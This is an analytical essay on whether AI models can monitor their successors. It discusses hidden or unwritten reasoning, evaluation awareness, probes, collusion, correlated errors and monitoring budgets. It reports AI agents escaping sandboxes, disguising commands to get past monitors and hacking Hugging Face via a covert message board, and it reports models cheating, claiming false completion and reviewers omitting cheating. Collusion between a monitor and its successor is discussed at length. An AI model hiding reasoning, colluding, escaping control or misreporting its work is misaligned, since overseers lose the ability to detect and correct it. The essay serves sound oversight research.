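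Models have been bad at controlling what they write while reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities built a test of more than 13,000 tasks in which a model must solve a problem while, for example, keeping certain words out of its reasoning. In March 2026, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported that 13 models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when told to would probably struggle to hide a plan there.

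GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in the year, is much better at it. With reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra also wrote substantially less in some tests when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only a series of actions, with no written reasoning.

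OpenAI also ran Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where it triggered about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, but a monitor that relies partly on written reasoning would also give fewer warnings if Astra wrote less of it. The number of warnings is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

AISI tested how much models can do without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The previous best was about six minutes. These results suggest that a model can now do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down, though the times are estimates of difficulty and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning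 a deception.

In the same tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving a given topic out of their reasoning, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. A long and complicated scheme would therefore be more likely to show in a model's reasoning than a short one. The models had been told to leave the topic out, and AISI has no figures for how often models do this unprompted.

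AISI also tested a monitor that could see a model's actions but none of its reasoning. The models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a model can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for DERWENT, the code name of a newer model from an unnamed developer. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and the 45% excludes those runs, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. AISI had also switched off the model's usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

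*Loss of Oversight* calls monitoring actions alone a floor for oversight, because it still works when the reasoning is unavailable, though only where harmful actions look harmful. The sandbox results suggest that this floor is getting lower, as newer models get better at escaping notice under this kind of monitoring. If a successor's reasoning became unreadable, its predecessor could monitor only its actions.

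Reading a model's reasoning still reveals things that its outputs alone would not. AISI found that an early version of Claude Mythos was more likely than Opus 4.6 to give answers that were misleading relative to its chain of thought. In another AISI test, Astra often acknowledged in its reasoning which targets were outside its task and attacked them anyway. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their activity records, but 凤凰网 reports that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. METR found no evidence that any of the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

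### Whether any frontier model already reasons unreadably

No leading developer has said that it uses neuralese in a frontier model, but whether GPT-6 Astra does is disputed. *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026) describes the model as sending intermediate results back through its network several times before it writes a token. That would let the model take more successive steps without writing, as neuralese does in *AI 2027*. The article is an opinion piece and also speculates that OpenAI wanted to know less about its models before selling shares to the public.

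Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* says that OpenAI disputes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that a new technique in the company's latest model might have made the model's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it did not intend this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the 41 authors who called on companies to protect such monitoring, told journalists that monitoring how models reason will become harder over time.

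How much reasoning a model leaves unwritten matters more to a monitor than the name of the technique. Every language model does some reasoning internally, and AISI's mathematics test shows that Astra can do much more of it than earlier models, whatever the reason. This makes Astra harder to monitor than its predecessors. But it still writes English that people and other models can read, so it is much easier to monitor than Agent-4, whose long chains of reasoning and memories are all in vectors. Google DeepMind likewise acknowledges that its model Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网.

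The experts whom AISI interviewed disagree about whether unwritten reasoning will replace written reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that if it did, one of the strongest sources of oversight would disappear. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition may push developers towards designs that abandon readable reasoning. Readability can also decline gradually, through many small changes that each improve performance. AISI points out that developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

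### Models that suspect a test

A chain of thought can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. In an AISI test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered this possibility in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A monitor that sees such a remark can give less weight to the good behaviour that follows.

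A model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that this makes no difference, and act as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was faking good behaviour in nearly every run. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where the suspicion affected a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found a connection in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but complains that the company doesn't say how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

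It is not obvious whether models behave better or worse when they think they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated. They obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, perhaps because they had misjudged what the tests were for. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A test that models recognise can therefore be useful for comparing them even if it is a poor guide to how often they will misbehave.

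A company might trust a monitor or its successor partly because it passed safety tests, but unreadable reasoning makes a pass weaker evidence. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. If a later model passed the same test while suspecting its purpose, the result would be less reassuring. Agent-3 has this problem with its honeypots because Agent-4 recognises them as tests. Neuralese makes the problem worse because Agent-3 can't tell from Agent-4's reasoning that it has recognised them.

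### Probes

Probes give a monitor another way to see what a model is thinking, and they don't require the monitor to share its language. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the numbers in one of the model's layers and combines them into a score:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the vector of the model's internal activity, w is a list of weights that set how much each number in h counts, and b is a constant. Researchers collect many examples of the model behaving deceptively and honestly, record h for each, and choose w and b so that the deceptive examples get higher scores. If the score later passes a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. Researchers don't need to know what any single number in h means, so the method could work on neuralese as well as on English.

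A weak monitor could run such a probe on everything its successor does, using little compute. *Loss of Oversight* reports that linear probes are starting to be used in production, while more advanced ways of examining a model's internals are still experimental. OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring because Astra's written reasoning has become less reliable. The interpretability company Goodfire sells a product that uses small classifiers of internal activity. According to Inc. Russia, this activity is harder to fake than outward behaviour.

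But a probe learns only from the examples researchers give it. Ideally, these would be cases where Agent-4 was really scheming, but researchers need the probe because they can't reliably identify those cases. They have to use staged deception instead, which may look different inside the model from real deception. A probe built for one model also may not work on its successor, since further training can change what the internal numbers represent. Researchers would have to rebuild or at least retest the probe for each generation.

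Probes also raise false alarms because a model may need to think about deception without intending to deceive, for example when it writes a thriller or checks another model's work. False alarms weakened the evidence from probes in *AI 2027* and in the real auditing game on sandbagging. Raising a probe's threshold removes some false alarms but misses more real deception.

A company can make a probe useless by training the model until the probe stops flagging it, because the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect. Penalising the chain of thought carries the same risk. Using probes only to detect misbehaviour avoids that pressure, but developers then need another way to correct the misbehaviour they find.

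Even an accurate probe is less persuasive than a written plan. *Loss of Oversight* ranks the chain of thought among the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers to act. A probe gives a score, and an expert has to explain why the score isn't a false alarm. OpenBrain's safety team has to make that case about Agent-4 without being able to read its reasoning.

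## Whether the monitor works for its overseers

Readable reasoning and accurate probes are of little use if the monitor doesn't tell people what it finds. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain assumes that Agent-3 will, because Agent-3 passes the company's honesty tests and nobody has caught it plotting. But a monitor can mislead its overseers even if it isn't siding with its successor. The scenario includes cases of a predecessor being careless, saying what its overseers want to hear, sharing its successor's blind spots, and taking its successor's side.

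### Four kinds of bad witness

Agent-3 is careless when it tests Agent-4, though it isn't protecting its successor. It doesn't think very carefully about how to give people an accurate impression, and it builds and runs the tests without checking whether they could expose a schemer. Agent-4 can recognise the honeypots because they are shorter and less complicated than real work.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 also tends to tell OpenBrain what it wants to hear, except in the narrow areas where its training could check honesty. If people ask about politics, it gives the median view of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows the people asking believe something else. If they ask about the AI race, it answers that there are serious theoretical concerns but that current methods seem to be working well so far, which sounds measured to OpenBrain's staff. Whether Agent-4 is safe to keep using is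 just as hard to check, and the company's leaders would prefer to hear that it is. Agent-3 does report the unwelcome result of the noise test, but that result is a measurement, which it can't soften as easily as an opinion.

A predecessor that tries to report accurately can still share its successor's blind spots. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3, with the same pretraining. Later training distorts Agent-3's idea of honesty, so that a false statement might not count as dishonest if it is "just a convenient turn of phrase". If Agent-4 inherits that idea, Agent-3 has no reason to flag it. The copies of Agent-3 do, in a way, try to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but they fail, partly because they, like OpenBrain's employees, cannot tell whether they have succeeded.

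Finally, Agent-4 colludes with its successor, Agent-5, instead of monitoring it. OpenBrain has no good replacement monitor. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor and leaves most of the monitoring to Agent-2. A cheaper and smarter version of Agent-3 would help, but Agent-3 doesn't understand the techniques for making one, and asking Agent-4 or Agent-5 to make it would defeat the purpose.

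In every case people see much the same log, with too few alarms, but the remedies differ. Better instructions may fix a monitor's carelessness, but they won't stop it from colluding.

### From weakness to trust

The main reason to trust a predecessor is that it seems too weak to scheme well. As an argument, this has five steps.

1. Working against a company for months without discovery takes great ability.
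2. The predecessor does not have that ability.
3. If it had been scheming, the company would therefore probably have noticed.
4. The company has noticed nothing, so the predecessor probably isn't scheming.
5. A model that isn't scheming will report what it finds.

The first four steps can matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models scheme, and that a company's tests catch 90% of weak schemers and never flag an honest model. After a clean record, the chance that a weak model is scheming falls from 20% to about 2%. If a more able schemer passes the same tests 70% of the time, a clean record lowers the chance only to about 15%. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty with each more able generation.

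The argument fails at the fifth step for Agent-3, which is unreliable but not scheming. *AI 2027* says in a note that OpenBrain got into trouble partly by trusting Agent-3's research too much. Agent-3's clean record was accurate, but it covered only whether Agent-3 was plotting.

The first step is also weaker for a monitor than for a model acting alone. A monitor can help its successor by not raising an alarm, which looks like an honest mistake. It doesn't need its own long-term plan, because a stronger successor can do the planning. A model might therefore be able to take part in a plot that it is too weak to run itself.

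Even where the argument works, it holds only up to a certain level of capability. Suppose T is the level at which a model could scheme undetected, and g is the largest capability gap across which a monitor can still do its job. A company that trusts monitors only because they are weak can use them on models up to about T + g. Above that level, any monitor capable enough to do the job is also capable enough to deceive the company. OpenBrain reaches this point with Agent-5, because Agent-4 might understand what Agent-5 is doing but is a schemer, and Agent-2 is too weak to monitor either of them. The company would need some other reason to trust its monitor, such as the readable reasoning that lets people check Safer-2's goals.

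### Reviewers that believe what they read

Models in early 2026 already had some of Agent-3's faults. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI control organisation Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On long, difficult tasks, the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, or cheated without making that clear. On some kinds of task, the researcher saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

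Having a separate copy of the model review the work helped, especially in straightforward cases. But reviewers often believed the write-up by the model that did the work. They were much more likely to miss cheating if their instructions didn't say what kind to look for, and occasionally missed it even when the instructions did. Runs with cheating tended to achieve less but look better, so a favorable review was sometimes a poor guide to real progress. When a model launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that made their reviews less critical, so a company should not let a successor write its monitor's instructions.

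Some reviewers noticed cheating and didn't mention it. In one case, the researcher asked a model to merge several approaches to a problem and describe how they differed. One approach cheated blatantly, but the model's summary didn't clearly say so. When the researcher asked about cheating, the model immediately said there had been some. This failure is easy to reduce, since a company can make its monitor answer a direct question about every piece of work, though the question has to cover the right kind of misconduct.

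Redwood Research suspects that this behavior arose because training rewarded work for looking good where graders could not easily check it. *AI 2027* gives a similar explanation for Agent-3. Redwood doesn't interpret any of the behavior as deliberate sabotage.

The account is limited evidence about monitors because it comes mainly from one person, who was giving the models unusually hard tasks with little supervision. The reviewers also were not an older generation checking a newer one, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The post gives a 70% chance that these particular problems will be greatly reduced within a year, but predicts that similar ones will persist where even experts often disagree about the quality of the work, as in much alignment research. A predecessor would also be reading write-ups by a more capable model, which could make misleading ones harder to detect.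 The post is therefore good evidence that a monitor can fail badly without scheming, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its current monitor fails this way.

### Making the same mistakes

A diligent monitor may still miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

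κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the models actually agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so c_exp is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.4. κ is 0 when mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the models always agree. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

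Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama was more accurate, at 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

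*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap on a larger scale. It compared 71 models on one set of questions and 349 on another. Among the 71, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

They also worked out what happens when one model's answers are used to mark another's. The judge accepts a wrong answer if it made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer if its own was wrong. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A predecessor is always judging a stronger model, so it could both pass faults that it shares with its successor and object to good work that it doesn't understand.

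Shared mistakes are also a problem when a predecessor grades its successor during training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers and found that the stronger models improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. When Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, the two make the same mistakes, so Agent-4 has no such differences to learn from.

These experiments used questions with fixed answers, and nobody was trying to deceive the judge. Models that get the same chemistry questions wrong won't necessarily miss the same sabotage. Goel and colleagues also note that they found a correlation, not a cause. To test for a cause, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do well.

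### Favouring familiar work

A judge may also prefer work because it resembles its own. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare answers from all four, though no model judged its own answers. Because one family's answers might really be better, the researchers compared how the same answers did with a judge from their own family and with the other judges. In all four families, answers did better with the judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

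Familiarity seems to explain much of the judges' favouritism towards their own family. On average, they assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned each token of other families' text, and allowing for this reduced the effect by 61%. But the judges' inconsistency was a bigger problem, since reversing the order of the same two answers changed the winner 55% of the time.

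A predecessor and its successor are often more closely related than other models in the same family, since one may have produced training data for the other. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those larger models judge the results. In one comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini, each judge gave the model trained on its own text a win rate averaging 24% above the mean of the two judges' figures for that model. The excess was 19% when the judge and the author of the text were parent and descendant, and 9% when they only belonged to the same family. But the effect almost vanished between GPT-4o and Llama, so a company can't assume that every related judge is biased.

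Little direct evidence exists on how older models judge their successors. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports one case, in which LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that handles images and text, tended to favour newer models in its line. Hiding which model wrote an answer may do little to reduce such bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judging medical answers all ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and concealing the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias.

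A predecessor does have an advantage over a successor that checks itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rated the same action in different settings. One coding test scored how well the ratings separated working code from faulty code, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being no better than guessing. The score was 0.99 when the model saw the code in a fresh conversation and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

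Models were more lenient toward code that appeared in their own side of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The effect was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the code. Khullar and colleagues point out that a monitor with this bias can look as if it is colluding even though it isn't scheming. A company that finds its monitor being lenient toward a successor should therefore first check how it presents the work to the monitor.

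Most of these biases shift a rating modestly. They would probably not make a predecessor overlook a password sent to an outside address, but they could matter when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for most of what Agent-4 does.

### Monitors from another company

A company could add a monitor that it has trained separately, or use one from a rival. The benefit depends on whether the new monitor misses different things. If two monitors each miss a share m of harmful acts, the chance that both miss the same act is:

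m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. If each monitor misses 20% of harmful acts and their misses are unrelated, 4% of harmful acts get past both. If ρ is 0.5, 12% get past both, and if ρ is 1, the second monitor catches nothing the first misses.

Models from different companies are less independent than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since any two forecasters who sensibly give an event a 10% chance will both be wrong if it happens. Monitors' misses could be less correlated than these forecast errors. But Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points in one set of models and seven in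 the other. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues saw the same trend across 130 models, which suggests that a rival's model may become less useful as a second opinion as both companies' models improve.

Models from different companies can also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent runs and further trains the Agent-2 that China stole from OpenBrain, so a monitor based on that model could share many blind spots with OpenBrain's models. A company would do better to measure how much two monitors' misses overlap than to assume the monitors are independent because different companies made them.

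A rival's model would have to read OpenBrain's most secret research to monitor Agent-4, which OpenBrain might accept under a treaty like AI 2040's but not in a race. OpenBrain's competitors are also three to nine months behind, so their models might be no better at following Agent-4 than Agent-3 is. A monitor that OpenBrain trained separately would keep its secrets safe, but would use computing power and start without a track record. Either monitor would add false alarms of its own. Either might also be as careless and eager to please as Agent-3, because companies that reward work for looking good could all end up with similar monitors.

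An independent monitor is still less likely to share its target's goals, which makes collusion harder. But strong AIs with different goals may make a deal. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, so it could be humans' best source on Agent-5. Instead, the two agree to support each other's interests against humans, and later design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both. Neither has to trust the other during the replacement, because a side that broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as all of the other side's.

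That arrangement depends on knowing how to build an AI that will keep to the agreement, which *AI 2027* describes as impossible today. A simpler deal, like the one between Agent-4 and Deep-1 in the scenario with rival companies, would require less, but the AIs would still need a way to communicate and something to offer. A company can make a deal harder by erasing the monitor's memory after each case and preventing it from replying to the model it watches. Proposing a deal is also risky for a schemer, because an honest monitor would report the offer. The company could send its monitors fake offers to see which ones report them.

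However, two misaligned models might not need a deal. If both expected to benefit from weaker human oversight, each could decide on its own not to report the other. Fake offers would not reveal this, but overseers might detect it by planting known faults in the successor's work, provided that the monitor could not tell them from real ones.

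## How much the monitor reads, and who acts on its alarms

A capable, honest monitor can still fail to prevent misbehaviour, either because it never reads the relevant work or because people let the work continue after an accurate alarm. How often either happens depends largely on how much computing power and staff time a company gives to monitoring. Both happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into another company's systems.

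### What a monitoring budget buys

In an example from *AI 2027*, OpenBrain spends 1% of its total computing power on monitoring and uses a monitor that costs 10% as much to run as Agent-4. If Agent-4 uses nearly all the rest, the monitor can cover about a tenth of its activity:

coverage = 1% / 10% = 10%

The chance of detecting a harmful act is this coverage multiplied by the catch rate, which is the share of harmful acts the monitor recognises when it reads them. With a catch rate of 80%, OpenBrain would detect 8% of Agent-4's harmful acts. A perfect monitor at the same cost would raise that only to 10%, while doubling the budget for the original monitor would raise it to 16%.

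How much protection 8% gives depends on how often the model has to misbehave. If OpenBrain chooses what to read at random, its chance of catching at least one of n harmful acts is:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.08)^n

The formula gives a detection chance of 8% for a single act, 57% for ten and 92% for thirty. Agent-4 would run a real risk of being caught if it had to sandbag on hundreds of tasks, but it would probably get away with planting one backdoor. The formula is optimistic because it treats each act as an independent chance of detection. A monitor that doesn't recognise one deliberately weak experiment will probably not recognise the next thirty either.

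In the scenario, Agent-3 checks every line of Agent-4's code. This is consistent with monitoring a tenth of Agent-4's activity if finished code is a small part of its output. OpenBrain could then read all the code and still see little of the reasoning, discarded experiments and messages behind it.

The monitoring budget covers less of the successor's activity when the successor needs less computing power than its monitor, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027. If Agent-3 needed twice as much as Agent-5 for the same amount of activity, 1% of OpenBrain's computing power would cover only half a percent of what Agent-5 does. In the scenario, Agent-3 is also slower and less capable than its successors, and OpenBrain runs it only in small quantities.

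Real models have also become cheaper as they improved. OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-4 than it did for the far more capable GPT-5 two years later. A company could get a cheap monitor by training a small model on a new model's outputs, but the small model might inherit the faults it was supposed to report.

A cheap monitor can also filter for an expensive one. Suppose the cheap monitor reads everything at 1% of the monitored model's cost, then passes the most suspicious 5% to a second monitor that costs as much to run as the monitored model. Together, the two monitors cost 6% as much as the monitored model. But the expensive monitor reads only what the cheap one passes on, so the cheap one still limits what the company can catch.

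OpenAI uses much more computing power for monitoring than OpenBrain does in AI 2027's example. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the amount varies a lot between workloads. At the rates in AI 2027's example, that would be enough to read everything twice. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because OpenBrain's 1% is a share of all its computing power and OpenAI's 20% applies only to the work it monitors. OpenAI published its figure a month after the summer's incident, so it may better reflect how much computing power a company will devote to monitoring after a serious failure than before one.

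### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a company's agents complete a million sessions, ten of which contain serious misbehaviour. Its monitor reads them all, catches 80% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The company gets 8 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is true is:

8 / (8 + 1,000) ≈ 0.8%

Only about 1 in 126 alarms is true, although the monitor is right about 99.9% of harmless sessions. Misbehaviour is so rare in this example that false alarms far outnumber true ones even at that low error rate. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 125,000.

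If a person needed half an hour to investigate each alarm, investigating them all would take about 500 hours, or a month's work for three people. Tracking the total number of alarms wouldn't help much, because the number of false ones would typically vary by about 30 from one set of a million sessions to the next by chance alone, and nobody would notice eight extra. Reading only a tenth of the sessions would save work, but it would reduce true and false alarms in the same proportion, so the odds that a given alarm is true wouldn't change.

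OpenBrain's leaders have seen enough false alarms to make dismissing the next one seem reasonable. They have ignored lie detectors for this reason, and the probes that fire on Agent-4 are unreliable too. Whether they should stop work after an alarm depends on more than its chance of being true, however. Stopping is worthwhile if:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is true, L is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the harm that stopping would cause. If p is 1 in 126, stopping is justified only if L is more than 126 times C. A takeover by Agent-4 would easily be that bad, so even a weak alarm could justify stopping. But the leaders are much surer of C than of L, because DeepCent is only two months behind. People who think Agent-4 is probably aligned can also tell themselves that each alarm is probably false, and they will usually be right.

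One solution is to make stopping less disruptive. Pausing a single session for half an hour disrupts almost no work, so a company can do it a thousand times to catch eight real cases. OpenBrain's leaders instead have to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 altogether, which is the most disruptive response available.

Another option is to check each alarm again in a different way. If a second check confirms 90% of the true alarms but only 1% of the false ones, the company is left with about 7 true alarms and 10 false ones. About four in ten alarms are then true, which is enough for people to take them seriously. The catch rate falls from 80% to 72%. This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful if both are similar models.

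The memo about Agent-4 combines evidence from the noise test and the probes, which point to the same conclusion. This makes it much stronger than an ordinary alarm, but not strong enough to settle the matter for the committee, which splits 6–4 in both endings.

### Which models companies use as monitors

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor read everything an agent saw and did, along with the agent's chain of thought. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom or local setups that OpenAI was still working to add. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

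The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling on other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not yet found any real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. It thought the agents were too eager to finish the tasks users had given them, and had seen no sign of goals beyond those tasks.

People may disagree about an alarm even when they have the whole transcript, as one strange case shows. An automated process had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions meant to make whoever was asking delete important files. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. Others thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

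OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything its employees independently reported, as well as other cases. This is reassuring about obvious misbehaviour, but it doesn't give a catch rate for subtler misbehaviour, because employees can report only what they notice.

One objection to using GPT-5.4 Thinking as the monitor was that a scheming model might decide not to report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that collusion was a concern, but thought the strongest models were still the best monitors for now, partly because the agents' main fault was an obsession with completing tasks. The researcher added that OpenAI in practice runs several monitors over each session, some of them older models, which therefore provide a second check.

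Anthropic's practice is closer to the one in AI 2027. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic has weaker models review transcripts of stronger models' internal use after the fact. A separate monitor searches training data for signs that a model has cheated to earn rewards, and Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against that monitor. It also says its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but it doesn't publish percentages. METR has since reviewed the risk report that contains these claims.

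A weaker monitor could be a smaller model of the same generation, trained on much the same data, rather than an older model. It would cost less but lack the long record that makes OpenBrain trust Agent-3. Google DeepMind also monitors its own agents, and Diario TI found that all three companies use several layers that depend on reading the models' reasoning.

The predecessor assumption is therefore only partly true of current practice. Companies do use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and some of the monitors are weaker or older than the models they watch. But no company in Diario TI's comparison relies on the previous generation in the way OpenBrain relies on Agent-3. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors usually come from the developer's own internal models and are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies.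 The post proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company to test whether the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent running without permission, and deserve trust.

Coverage also varies much more between kinds of work than a figure like 99.9% suggests. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some traffic. At that rate, a model could misbehave in about 350 sessions before there was an even chance that the monitor had read one of them. Claude models have gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and those sessions were part of this sampled traffic. OpenAI's incident in July also began in cybersecurity tests, which the monitors that read reasoning did not cover.

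### The Hugging Face incident

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more persistent research model that it never meant to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access and was supposed to be isolated from the others. But they all installed software through the same internal service, and they found a way to leave one another messages there.

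Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and they became more likely to try something outside the rules the longer they worked.

METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI to study what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

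In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. El Diario de Sonora reported that the agents gave themselves high scores, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), their efforts did not improve their scores.

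The agents described all of this openly in their reasoning. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this might be outside the intended scope. Others saw what was happening on the board, called it unethical and left. A much weaker model could have recognised the attack from either kind of remark, so the capability gap between the monitor and the monitored model had little to do with the failure.

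OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning and was using them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal coding, but it didn't run them on these tests. It had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because the tests were meant to measure how well the models could hack. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, since one that only read the transcripts and alerted people wouldn't have affected the agents' performance until someone intervened.

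Even without those monitors, people had several chances to notice.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to the test and advised that it need not stop |
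| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face a day later |

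The alarm of 27 June was accurate, and investigators found its cause. They also discovered that the agents were using the service as a message board. But the test was supposed to involve hacking, which may have made signs of hacking look normal. In AI 2027, the probes on Agent-4 raise a similar difficulty.

On 5 July, OpenAI treated the alarm as a security problem. Its staff closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. The agents were still as ready to look for such routes as before. By 8 July they were back on the internet and had set up a new board, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

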